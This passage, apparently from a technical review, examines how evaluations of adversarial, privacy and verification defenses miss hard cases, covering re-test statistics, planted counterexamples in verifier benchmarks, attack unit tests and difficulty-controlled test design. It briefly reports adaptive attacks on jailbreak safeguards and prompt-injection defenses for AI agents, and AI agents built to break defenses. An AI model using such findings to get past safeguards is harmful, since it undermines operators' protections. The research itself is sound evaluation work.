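Of the 49 models in Croce and Hein's data, 48 had a lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The failure rate is therefore 98%, 27% or 16%, depending on how large a gap counts as a failure.

The size of the drop can also be a poor measure of how much a defense helps. Four of the nine defenses that optimize during use lost fewer than 10 points, and these were the same four that made the underlying model less robust. One of them had a reported robust accuracy of 57.8%, which fell to 52.2% in the re-test, but the model scored 53.9% without the defense. The drop was small because the underlying model was already robust. Another defense fell from 69.7% to 33.7%, yet it helped more than any of the others, since its model scored 0% without it.

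Five of the nine defenses failed if failure means losing more than 10 points. Five also failed if it means doing no better than the model alone, but only one defense failed by both definitions.

Some standards also make failure nearly inevitable. The five defenses in the last row had attack success rates near zero on static attacks, so almost any change would be an increase. PIGuard's rise from 0% to 28% is a serious failure, but a standard that counts any increase as failure would also count a rise to 1%.

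A method can also fail a re-test even if its original paper was not wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed used fluent prompts to attack published jailbreak safeguards, several of which had originally been tested on gibberish. They call this a harder test and say their results are "not a correction of the original papers".

### How researchers chose the methods

The 2018 study comes closest to a census, so its count of seven of nine has no sampling error if the question is only about that conference. But the count depends on which defenses Athalye and colleagues included. They left out two with mathematical proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers who can't see inside the model, and they included a detector whose designers said it wasn't intended as a defense. Counting the two proven defenses as sound would give seven of 11, or 64%, while dropping the detector would give six of eight,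 or 75%.

Carlini and Wagner chose their papers by date, so they had little room to pick easy targets. The weakness of their sample is its age, since the papers come from the first year or so of work on detection.

Tramèr and colleagues required each defense to illustrate a distinct idea. If they believed two would fail in the same situations, they took only one, so their selection depended partly on how they expected defenses to fail. They reported every defense they initially selected, which rules out the possibility that they left out any that withstood the attacks. The designers of 12 of the 13 defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply. The individual results are therefore solid, but the 13 failures out of 13 can't be used to estimate how often defenses fail.

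Including only one defense per idea also changes what the count measures. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, point out that dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training that differ only in training details. An attack that breaks one would very likely break the others, and the basic method has held up well. Counting papers instead of ideas would count this one success dozens of times.

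### What small samples allow

Seven failures in a random sample of nine defenses are compatible with almost any overall failure rate between 40% and 97%. If 40% of all defenses failed, a sample of nine would contain seven or more failures about 2.5% of the time. If 97% failed, it would contain seven or fewer about 3% of the time. Twelve failures out of 12 are more informative, since a true rate of 74% would produce that result less than 3% of the time, but a true rate of 80% would still produce it about 7% of the time. It would take 72 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that at least 95% of defenses fail.

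These calculations don't account for attackers deliberately choosing which defenses to test. Suppose only half of all defenses fail, but experienced attackers are right 95% of the time when they pick one they expect to fail. If they pick 12 this way, all 12 will fail in more than half of such studies. The true failure rate hardly affects the result as long as there are enough weak defenses to choose from.

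Papers on language-model benchmarks rarely report how uncertain their results are. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 such papers that found only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The defenses nobody re-tested

To build a benchmark for AI agents that attack defenses, Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 research papers from the previous ten years. A language model picked out 1,652 that might propose defenses against adversarial examples. The researchers narrowed these to 211 that clearly did, had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours on each, they got the code from only 46 papers to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions.

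They also count more than 30 published defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. That is about 2% of the 1,652 papers, some of which aren't about defenses. The share of defenses known to be broken is therefore tiny, and so is the share that anyone has carefully re-tested.

Publication habits make re-tested defenses look worse than average. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics don't usually consider breaking a single defense a research contribution, so attackers publish when they can break several at once. A paper reporting that one defense survived is probably even harder to publish. One exception is *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested a defense that restricts an AI agent's actions from outside the model. The attack succeeded 4.2% of the time before it was adapted and 2.6% afterward. But an attacker who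 can adapt can always fall back on the original attack, so the lower rate suggests noise or a weak search for adapted attacks. The paper calls its results preliminary and has a sample size of three.

Other kinds of selection hide failures. Aerni and colleagues left out several well-known privacy defenses because other researchers had already broken them. Croce and Hein write that several authors didn't reply or couldn't provide their models. If weak defenses are more likely to be missing, 13 of 49 is too low.

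AI agents could eventually re-test every defense whose code runs, which would remove much of this selection. In early 2025, the best agent that Carlini and colleagues tried broke only 21% of the real defenses in their benchmark. Giving an agent the paper that had already broken a defense didn't significantly help, so surviving these agents was a very weak test. Models have improved a great deal since then.

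The share of papers that use adaptive attacks is a poor guide to how often safety tests miss the cases a defense cannot handle, because the designers of most of the 13 defenses broken in 2020 had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no papers used such attacks in 2017, one third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. They took the first two figures from the 2017 and 2018 re-tests, so the samples are small. For AI agents, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations still use a fixed attack strategy, but gives no figure.

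### What has survived

Adversarial training has the best record among defenses that come without a proof of robustness. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues couldn't push its accuracy under attack below the claimed level. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered the original CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack from 47.0% to 44.0%, while several newer defenses lost more than 30 percentage points. The model's designers had trained and tested it with a strong attack, and they claimed only the accuracy that remained under that attack.

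A method that survives a re-test may still be weak, because the re-test shows only that its claim was about right. The other survivor from 2018, a variant called cascade adversarial training, had claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual budget. Ordinary adversarial training scored over 70% at the same budget.

Adversarial training also has limits. Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial models with altered pictures, note that it scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of alteration. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) describes a benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack on 16 models. Against the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. Talluri also reports a 2025 finding that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

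Randomized smoothing has survived because it comes with a proof. The program adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label appears with probability *p*, no alteration smaller than

R = σ · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

can change the winner. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 95%, R is about 0.41. Moving all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the usual 8/255 is an alteration of size 1.74, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. An attacker who succeeds at 1.74 hasn't broken the method, because it never promised anything at that distance. Zhang and colleagues add that the guaranteed radius is typically smaller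 than changes people can't see.

Differential privacy has held up for the same reason, and the protection it guarantees likewise depends on its privacy parameter. The DP-SGD models that did well in canary tests had guarantees too weak to be meaningful, so the evidence that they protect privacy is experimental, like the evidence for adversarial training.

### Sorting the causes

A failed re-test doesn't by itself show that the original test covered only easy cases. One way to find the cause is to ask what would have prevented the mistake.

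| Case | What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| SELENA, a privacy defense | The tests lacked near-duplicates with conflicting labels, which its design makes it leak | Missed structural worst case |
| Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons | The designers' attack took a single step and didn't average over the randomness | Weak attack |
| SODEF, one of the nine defenses that optimize during use | Most of the "attacked" pictures were unaltered | Faulty test |
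| Three neural-network verifiers | SoundnessBench exposed programming errors | Bug in the method |
| Privacy defenses said to beat DP-SGD | None of the original comparisons used a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy | Inflated claim |

SODEF's designers ran AutoAttack on a different model and tested SODEF on the resulting pictures. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it can't fool a model, and the other model was robust, so many of the test pictures were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy for SODEF this way and 52.2% with an attack that altered every picture. Inspecting the pictures was enough to find this problem, without any theory about SODEF's weaknesses.

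Researchers disagree about some cases. Zhang and colleagues, who separated a guardrail's refusals from the model's, attribute the privacy results to attack strength. They contrast this with the problem they study, in which a test credits a defense with results that something else produced. Their explanation fits HAMP, which needed a better attack, but not RelaxLoss or DFKD, where only the choice of records changed.

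Causes also overlap. Activation pruning failed because of a weak attack, but the attack was weak partly because the defense's randomness spoiled the gradient. All seven defenses that failed in the 2018 study had designs that masked the gradient. Their tests therefore gave little or no weight to the hidden errors, while the papers claimed robustness to them, so all three conditions for an easy regime hold.

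Seven of nine is therefore the best available count of this specific problem, rather than of all failures, but it covers only one conference in one year. Tramèr and colleagues sorted their 13 cases mainly by what made each new attack work, so their sorting doesn't yield a similar figure.

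## Test cases built to be hard

If ordinary test suites seldom contain the inputs on which a method fails, researchers can make such inputs themselves, such as mislabeled canaries in privacy tests and distilled model organisms. Many of these inputs are *planted instances*, whose makers start from a known answer and try to make it hard to find.

Some constructed test cases check the method itself. If a verifier reports that a property holds in a network with a deliberately hidden counterexample, evaluators know the verifier is wrong without needing another tool to show it. Other constructed cases check the attack that evaluators use to judge a defense. If the attack can't find an adversarial example that is known to exist, its failure against the defense is poor evidence that the defense works.

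### Counterexamples hidden in a network

In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported that every property in the transformer benchmark held. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside solver that Marabou used. In 2026, ACT received credit for 200 proofs on the same benchmark.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks for which they already knew that some properties were false. They made each network in four steps:

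1. They chose 20 random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers each and gave each input one of two labels at random.
2. For ten of the inputs, they picked a counterexample near a corner of the permitted range, moving every number by at least 98% of the perturbation budget. The other ten got none, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.
3. They trained the network to mislabel the planted counterexamples and label everything else in the permitted ranges correctly.
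4. They attacked the network with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each, and discarded any planted counterexample if an attack succeeded on its input.

The training in the third step minimizes the sum of two losses,

L = L<sub>planted</sub> + L<sub>adversarial</sub>.

The first loss is the average of max(0, s<sub>right</sub> − s<sub>wrong</sub> + 0.01) over the planted counterexamples, where s<sub>right</sub> is the score of the right label and s<sub>wrong</sub> is the score of the chosen wrong label. It reaches zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01 on every counterexample, so it doesn't reward a bigger lead, which would make the counterexample easier for a gradient search to find. The second loss is the one used in ordinary adversarial training.

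The two goals conflict, and correcting the network on one altered input often broke it on earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the 300 most recent altered versions of each input. When they used only the latest version, as adversarial training usually does, no counterexample stayed hidden in any of the four settings. With 300 versions, an average of between 5.8 and 10 out of 10 stayed hidden.

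The finished suite has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, out of 260 attempted. In the two networks where the distance was measured, with budgets of 0.2 and 0.5, the counterexamples were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from an input that the network labels correctly.

Three verifiers reported false proofs. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, did so for all ten false properties in two networks with average pooling, which replaces small patches of a picture with their averages. Both tools used a software library that assumed the patches sit exactly side by side, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they didn't. Because the tools shared this error, their agreement would have misled anyone who took it as confirmation. The library's developers have since fixed it. Two of SoundnessBench's developers also work on α,β-CROWN, so they exposed a mistake in their own tool.

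The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which reported 29 false proofs on three networks. Its developers suspect the outside solver again, but nobody has found the exact cause.

PyRAT gave no wrong answers, but it left many properties undecided, and a verifier can't give a wrong answer when it runs out of time. Even among properties without a planted counterexample, it proved at most 45% for any type of network and none for networks with average pooling.

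To see how large an error must be before the suite reveals it, Zhou and colleagues broke two verifiers by making them shrink the ranges they analyze. On four networks, the first false proof appeared only when the ranges had shrunk by 26% to 50%. Every planted counterexample lies within 2% of the edge of the permitted range, so shrinking the range by 5% is enough to exclude it. The suite can still miss an error of that size, probably because the broken verifiers run out of time before completing a false proof.

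### The same network with more unsettled neurons

Verification is slow because of unsettled neurons, whose sign can change within the permitted range. According to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), a network with 1,000 neurons, 100 of them unsettled, is probably much easier to verify than a network with 200 neurons, all unsettled.

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, uses this to make old benchmarks harder. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unsettled neurons. A single neuron shows how such a rewrite can work. Take max(0, z) with z = 2x + 1 and x between 0 and 1, so that z is always positive and the neuron is settled. Now replace it with

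max(0, 2 + p − q), where p = max(0, z − 2) and q = max(0, 2 − z).

| x | z | p | q | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The outputs agree for every x, including values outside this range. But z − 2 can be negative or positive, so p and q are both unsettled.

Suppose the property is that the output exceeds 2x by at least 0.75. In the original network, the output is exactly 2x + 1, so the difference is 1 and the proof is immediate. In the rewritten network, the best sloped bounds of the kind CROWN uses show only that the difference is at least 0.5. The verifier has to split the range at x = 0.5, which makes p and q linear in each half and brings the bound back to 1. In a network with many inputs, rewriting *k* neurons like this can force the verifier to consider up to 2<sup>k</sup> cases.

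A rewritten network can also help check a verifier's soundness, even if nobody knows whether the property is true. The right answer must be the same for the original and rewritten networks, apart from rounding. If the verifier answers "holds" for one and finds a valid counterexample in the other, one of its answers is wrong.

### Logic problems turned into networks

Edoardo Manino, one of the competition's organizers, created SAT ReLU, a set of 100 random 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks. Fifty of the formulas have a solution and 50 don't.

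Each input of the network stands for one variable and may take any value from 0 to 1. For the clause "a or b or not c", a neuron can compute max(0, c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if they violate the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is violated. Two more neurons per variable make the second output positive if any input is strictly between 0 and 1. The property is that no input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. Any counterexample is therefore a solution to the formula, and the property is true exactly when the formula has no solution.

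The formulas have up to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. Random 3-SAT is hardest for SAT solvers at around 4.26 clauses per variable, so most of this range is easy for them. If Manino had spread the ratios of clauses to variables evenly, only about one formula in eight would be within 0.25 of 4.26.

The even split between solvable and unsolvable formulas helps make only the unsolvable half of the suite hard. With 50 or more variables, hardly any formula with fewer than four clauses per variable is unsolvable, so the larger unsolvable formulas must come from near the peak in difficulty or just above it. The solvable ones can come from any lower ratio, where solutions are plentiful. The 2026 results fit this. Eight of the 13 tools found all 50 counterexamples and two more found 49, but only five proved all 50 true properties. However, the peak was measured in experiments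 with SAT solvers, and different formulas may be hard for a verifier that works on the network.

### Results in the 2026 competition

The competition used ReluSplitter, SAT ReLU and a new, smaller version of SoundnessBench with two networks. Each cell below gives the numbers of counterexamples found, properties proved and incorrect results, from Ladner and colleagues' published tables.

| Tool | SoundnessBench (60 instances) | ReluSplitter (120) | SAT ReLU (100) |
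|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 / 14 / 1 | 24 / 96 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 39 / 14 / 0 | 24 / 96 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 / 14 / 8 | 24 / 84 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 7 / 14 / 0 | 24 / 70 / 0 | 50 / 39 / 0 |
| ACT | No result | 18 / 90 / 0 | 50 / 1 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 / 11 / 0 | 24 / 28 / 0 | 34 / 31 / 14 |

On ReluSplitter, the tools differ widely in how many proofs they found but hardly at all in how many counterexamples. SuperSimple, which never splits, found all 24 counterexamples but only 28 of the 96 proofs. The 120 instances include some of the original networks as well as rewritten ones, and the totals combine the two, so they don't show how much difficulty the rewriting added. Nguyen also works on NeuralSAT, but three other tools found more proofs than it did, so there is no sign that the construction favored it.

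The best tools can now find nearly all the counterexamples hidden in SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of the 60 properties, and at most 46 are false if the 14 proofs are right.

The organizers knew the right answers for SAT ReLU in advance but didn't use them for scoring. As in the other benchmarks, they relied on at least one tool to find each counterexample. This made no difference for SAT ReLU, because the tools found all 50 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers in future competitions.

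### Testing the attack instead of the defense

Evaluators of image classifiers need to know whether a failed attack means that the defense is strong or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, adapted an idea from software engineering, where a "unit test" checks one component of a program separately. Their test works as follows:

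1. Take a test picture and make two groups of altered copies. The inner copies stay well within the perturbation budget, and the outer copies use all of it.
2. Keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last. Train a new last layer to tell inner copies from outer ones, and skip the picture if it can't do this perfectly.
3. The new classifier labels the original picture "inner". Every outer copy is therefore an adversarial example within the budget.
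4. Run the original attack on the new classifier and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures. Evaluators also try random guessing, with about as many attempts as the attack uses, to check that the test isn't too easy.

For example, suppose the classifier that rounds its single input to the nearest 0.05 is given an original input of 0.50, which the attacker may move anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. The inner copies lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and the only outer copy is 0.60. The new last layer labels an input "outer" if it rounds to 0.60. PGD starts at 0.50, where the slope is still zero, so it never moves and fails the test. Four random guesses would find an "outer" input about 41% of the time. The evaluator learns that PGD is useless here without knowing whether the real classifier makes any mistakes.

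Defenses with a detector need two versions of the test. In the first, the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector doesn't flag. An attack that ignores the detector may pass, because the detector was tuned for another task and may flag very little. In the second, the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector *does* flag, which is hard for an attack that ignores it.

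Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, including thermometer encoding, Mixup Inference and The Odds are Odd, and 11 of the evaluations failed.

Earlier work had already broken most of these defenses, so the most convincing results are for two that nobody had broken. For one, the original attack found an adversarial example on only 4% of the pictures in the test. That low rate led the researchers to a programming error that let the model change while the attack was running. After they fixed it and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on every picture in the test, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defense was a detector that the original attack had ignored. A better attack cut its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

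The test missed two weak evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly, but the designers had set it to move each picture away from the label the classifier predicted rather than from the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this problem because its new classifier always labels the original picture correctly. In the other, random guessing already succeeded on more than 75% of the pictures, so the test was too easy.

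Evaluators can make the test harder by using more inner copies or fewer outer ones. They can also move the boundary between the two groups closer to the outer copies, which leaves less room for adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. This gives designers a lot of freedom to make the test easy enough to pass, so the comparison with random guessing is essential. A pass doesn't show that the attack works if random guessing does just as well on the same version.

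All 13 defenses turned out to be weak, so the results don't show how often the test would reject a good evaluation. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they broke the defenses they targeted. A failure shows that a better attack may exist, not that the defense is weak.

The test itself can't detect problems that arise in the classifier's last layer, because it replaces that layer. AutoAttack would probably pass the standard version for a dummy-class defense, because the new last layer lacks the dummy classes that can make the attack fail. Zimmermann and colleagues advise designers of unusual defenses to adapt the test to their own designs.

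### Cases chosen because a method failed on them

Nobody has a comparable way to plant mistakes for a language model to make in ordinary conversation, but test makers can collect questions that models have already gotten wrong.

Selecting cases this way can make comparisons unfair. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, but only ten of these are the same. On a suite of the questions A failed, A would score 0% and B would score 90%, although the two are equally good. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) raises this kind of objection, arguing that adversarially built test sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that a benchmark should measure.

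Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that require graduate-level expertise, shows how strong the effect can be. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the exam's makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This made low scores almost inevitable for those models. When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%.

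This selection also collects faulty questions. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 2% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. Rejecting every question where the models match the official answer leaves 9.8 sound questions and two faulty ones out of every 100 submitted, so about 17% of the final test is faulty. The real figure may be similar for some subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. In an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 63% of the apparent errors it examined to flaws in the benchmarks.

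Planted counterexamples largely avoid the problem of faulty answers, because anyone can run the network and see that it gives the wrong label. Questions that are easy for people have a similar advantage, since ordinary people can check the answers.

Whether the unfairness matters depends on the claim. If A's designers say that it never fails on a certain kind of question, the questions it failed are good evidence against that claim, but poor evidence that B is better. To compare the two, testers should choose cases on which several different models failed, or leave the models used for selection out of the ranking.

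Even cases chosen for a general reason can favor one method. ACT came tenth in the competition, but on ReluSplitter it proved 90 properties, more than NeuralSAT or PyRAT. These proofs have some support, unlike ACT's proofs on the transformer benchmark, because the two leading tools proved all 96 true properties. A ranking based only on these rewritten networks would have placed ACT among the best tools.

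### Artificial cases

A second objection, that built cases are unlike anything a method will meet in use, matters little when those cases expose a false proof. Soundness is a claim about every network a verifier accepts, so a single false proof refutes it, however strange the network. Zhou and colleagues compare their suite to fuzzing, in which programmers feed odd inputs to software to find bugs. The pooling error they found could equally have produced false proofs about ordinary networks.

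The objection is stronger when a method passes, because a verifier that passes may still make mistakes that appear only in larger networks or in layers that the suite doesn't include. The original SoundnessBench networks have at most 75 inputs, while VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has 150,528. Zhou and colleagues kept their networks small because verifiers would have timed out on large ones without revealing any errors.

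Planting an answer can also make a case too easy, as it does with random 3-SAT formulas built around a chosen solution. But Xu and Li proved in *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* that another family of random constraint problems can remain exponentially hard even with planted solutions.

### Developers who know the recipe

Once researchers publish a construction, developers can design their tools for it. SobolBox has a search mode for benchmarks whose inputs must be 0 or 1. This mode suits SAT ReLU, where SobolBox found 49 of the 50 counterexamples. The approach is legitimate because the counterexamples are real, but the result is weak evidence of how well SobolBox searches other networks.

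The way SoundnessBench plants counterexamples allows a similar shortcut. In the original suite, they all lie near a corner of the permitted range, and a range with ten inputs has only 1,024 corners. A developer who knew this could start a search from each corner. With 75 inputs, there are far too many corners for this to work.

Keeping the planted answers secret helps, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows how the test makers choose them. Zhou and colleagues recommend rechecking the counterexamples whenever a verifier adds a new attack, and training new networks against that attack if it finds the counterexamples. Building test cases in several unrelated ways also helps, since a shortcut for one is unlikely to work on the others. SuperSimple had no incorrect results on SoundnessBench or ReluSplitter but 14 on SAT ReLU.

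Test makers should also report built cases separately from natural ones, because an average can hide the errors that the built cases were meant to expose. Eight of NeuralSAT's 35 answers on SoundnessBench were incorrect, which gave it a negative score that the organizers counted as zero. Without those errors, it would have received about 51 points, so they lowered its overall score by roughly 3%, and it still came fourth.

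## Choosing difficulty with the help of complexity theory

ReluSplitter makes verification harder by adding unsettled neurons, but the competition's totals don't show how many of them a verifier can handle. To find out, a test maker could build networks with 10, 20, 40 and 80 unsettled neurons and record how each verifier performs on each one. This is *complexity-aware test design*, which means finding the quantity that drives how much computation a method needs or how many errors it makes, varying that quantity, and reporting performance at each value.

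Complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require, can help identify a quantity that controls a problem's difficulty. Some problems that are hard in general become easy when one quantity, *k*, is small. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if it can be solved in time at most some function of *k* times a polynomial in the size of the input. Verifying a ReLU network is an example, with *k* as the number of unsettled neurons. Splitting on all of them gives at most 2<sup>k</sup> cases, each a linear optimization problem that can be solved in polynomial time. Even a huge network with five unsettled neurons therefore requires solving at most 32 such problems.

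### The procedure, worked for a verifier

1. Write down the claim and the inputs it covers.
2. Look for a dial in the method's design or in a proof that the problem is hard.
3. Run a small pilot to check that cost or errors really change with it.
4. Build many cases at each setting, continue until the method fails, and keep everything else fixed.
5. Run all methods under the same limits and count timeouts as unsolved.
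6. Report results at every setting and mark the settings that the claim covers.

Suppose the claim is that a verifier can settle whether a certain image classifier is robust at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The number of unsettled neurons is the obvious dial, but changing it directly means rewriting the network. The budget is easier to change, and it controls how many neurons are unsettled. A neuron in the first layer computes z = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> + b. If its value on the original picture is z*, and each input may move by ε in either direction, the neuron is unsettled when

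ε > |z*| / (|w<sub>1</sub>| + … + |w<sub>n</sub>|).

With z* = 0.6 and weights whose sizes add up to 30, this threshold is 0.02. The neuron is settled at a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016) and unsettled at 8/255 (about 0.031). Raising the budget can only unsettle more neurons.

The report for 100 pictures might look like this (all numbers are invented):

| Budget | Median unsettled neurons | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
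|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 12 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/255 | 35 | 84 | 4 | 12 |
| 4/255 | 110 | 41 | 17 | 42 |
| 8/255 | 290 | 6 | 58 | 36 |
| 16/255 | 600 | 0 | 95 | 5 |

Undecided cases are most common at middle budgets, just as hard formulas are most common in the middle range of random 3-SAT. Cases are easier to decide at small budgets because the margins are wide, and at large budgets because there are plenty of counterexamples. This verifier would score 96.5% on a suite split evenly between the smallest and largest budgets, but 58% on a suite with only the middle budget. The table also shows that the claim about 8/255 is false, since over a third of the pictures are undecided at that budget.

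The pilot matters because the number of unsettled neurons, which is used to set difficulty, may depend on which verifier computes it. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through a network with four hidden neurons. The verifier's first bounds leave the signs of all four unsettled, which gives 16 combinations. Tighter bounds then show that one neuron, whose range had seemed to run from −0.16 to 0.9, never goes below zero, so eight combinations remain. A test maker who compares several verifiers should therefore count unsettled neurons the same way for all of them.

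### Dials in existing benchmarks

Several benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition already have a setting that adjusts difficulty. The traffic-sign benchmark uses five budgets for each of nine combinations of picture and network. But Ladner and colleagues report only totals, so readers can't see the budget at which the tools stop finding answers.

Other benchmarks don't raise the difficulty far enough. The benchmark on wear in aircraft parts varies both the size of the change and the number of inputs that change, yet seven tools solved every instance. TLL Verify Bench has 30 networks of each of eight sizes, but only 32 of the 240 networks fit within the six-hour limit on total running time. Five tools solved all 32, so the results don't show where those tools would fail.

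Konstantin Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows what can go wrong when other things change along with the difficulty setting. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make their robustness provable. He tested each classifier on 10,000 pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of these 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out.

| Pictures and budget | Timeouts, ordinary network | Timeouts, wider network |
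|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10, timeouts were far more common at the smaller budget, 2/255, than at 8/255. This doesn't contradict the formula above, because each network was trained for its own budget, so the weights differed too. The networks for 8/255 also mislabel more than 40% of unaltered pictures, and a mislabeled picture is its own counterexample. Width doesn't reliably control difficulty either, since widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255.

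### Sampling by running time

Kaulen used running time as the measure of difficulty and was not trying to isolate the effect of the budget. He sorted each network's tasks into four groups: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timeouts. For each network, he drew two tasks from each of the two fastest groups and three from each of the other two, which gave 60 instances in total.

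Timeouts are therefore 18 of the 60 instances, or 30%, although they were only 5% of the original tasks. This is a sensible way to spend a limited testing budget. A random sample of 60 would contain about three timeouts, too few to compare tools on them. But the raw score no longer estimates how a tool would do on the original tasks. To recover that, evaluators weight each group by its original size:

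estimated share solved = Σ (N<sub>g</sub>/N) · (k<sub>g</sub>/n<sub>g</sub>),

where N<sub>g</sub> of the N original tasks belong to group *g*, and the tool solved k<sub>g</sub> of the n<sub>g</sub> instances drawn from it.

In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, or 63%. The benchmark's description gives the size of only the timeout group, and the results don't list which instances each tool solved, so the other group sizes and the split of the 38 below are invented.

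| Time in Kaulen's run | Original tasks | In the suite | Solved | Estimated solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 50,000 | 12 | 12 | 50,000 |
| 10–100 s | 5,000 | 12 | 12 | 5,000 |
| 100–1,000 s | 2,006 | 18 | 14 | 1,560 |
| Timeout | 2,994 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60,000 | 60 | 38 | 56,560 |

The same results give a raw score of 63% and a reweighted score of 94%. Both are correct, but they measure different things. The reweighted score is also fragile, since one failure among the 12 fastest instances would lower it by about seven percentage points, while one more success among the timeouts would raise it by only 0.3 points.

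This calculation is too crude because it treats the six networks as one. Kaulen drew three timeouts from each network, whether it had 132 or 1,433 of them, so each sampled timeout represents 44 original timeouts in one network and 478 in another. A tool that solved only the three from the network with the most timeouts would solve 17% of the timeouts in the suite but an estimated 48% of the original ones. Evaluators should apply the weights separately to each network, and anyone who builds such a suite should publish the size of every group.

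The groups also depend on the strengths and weaknesses of one tool, α,β-CROWN. It had already failed on all 18 timeout tasks, so a rival with different weaknesses has an advantage on them. α,β-CROWN still came first, with 27 proofs to Vibecheck's 22, and its win is more convincing given this disadvantage. But a rival that is slow on the tasks α,β-CROWN finishes in seconds loses little, because those tasks make up only a fifth of the suite. Running several tools first and grouping each task by its fastest time would reduce both effects.

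### Varying the network, then filtering

GDVB, a generator that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, creates verification problems by systematically varying features of one network, such as the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the verifier NeuralSAT, says that NeuralSAT's developers wanted such problems because existing benchmarks encourage developers to add shortcuts, such as a quick attack or a single round of bounds. Success with these shortcuts is little evidence of how well a verifier performs when it has to search.

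Duong and colleagues used GDVB to test VeriStable, a successor to NeuralSAT. Starting from one classifier of handwritten digits, they generated 38 networks and 16 robustness properties with varying budgets, which gave 608 problems. They then ran two rival verifiers, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, for 200 seconds on each problem and removed every problem that either solved, which left 90.

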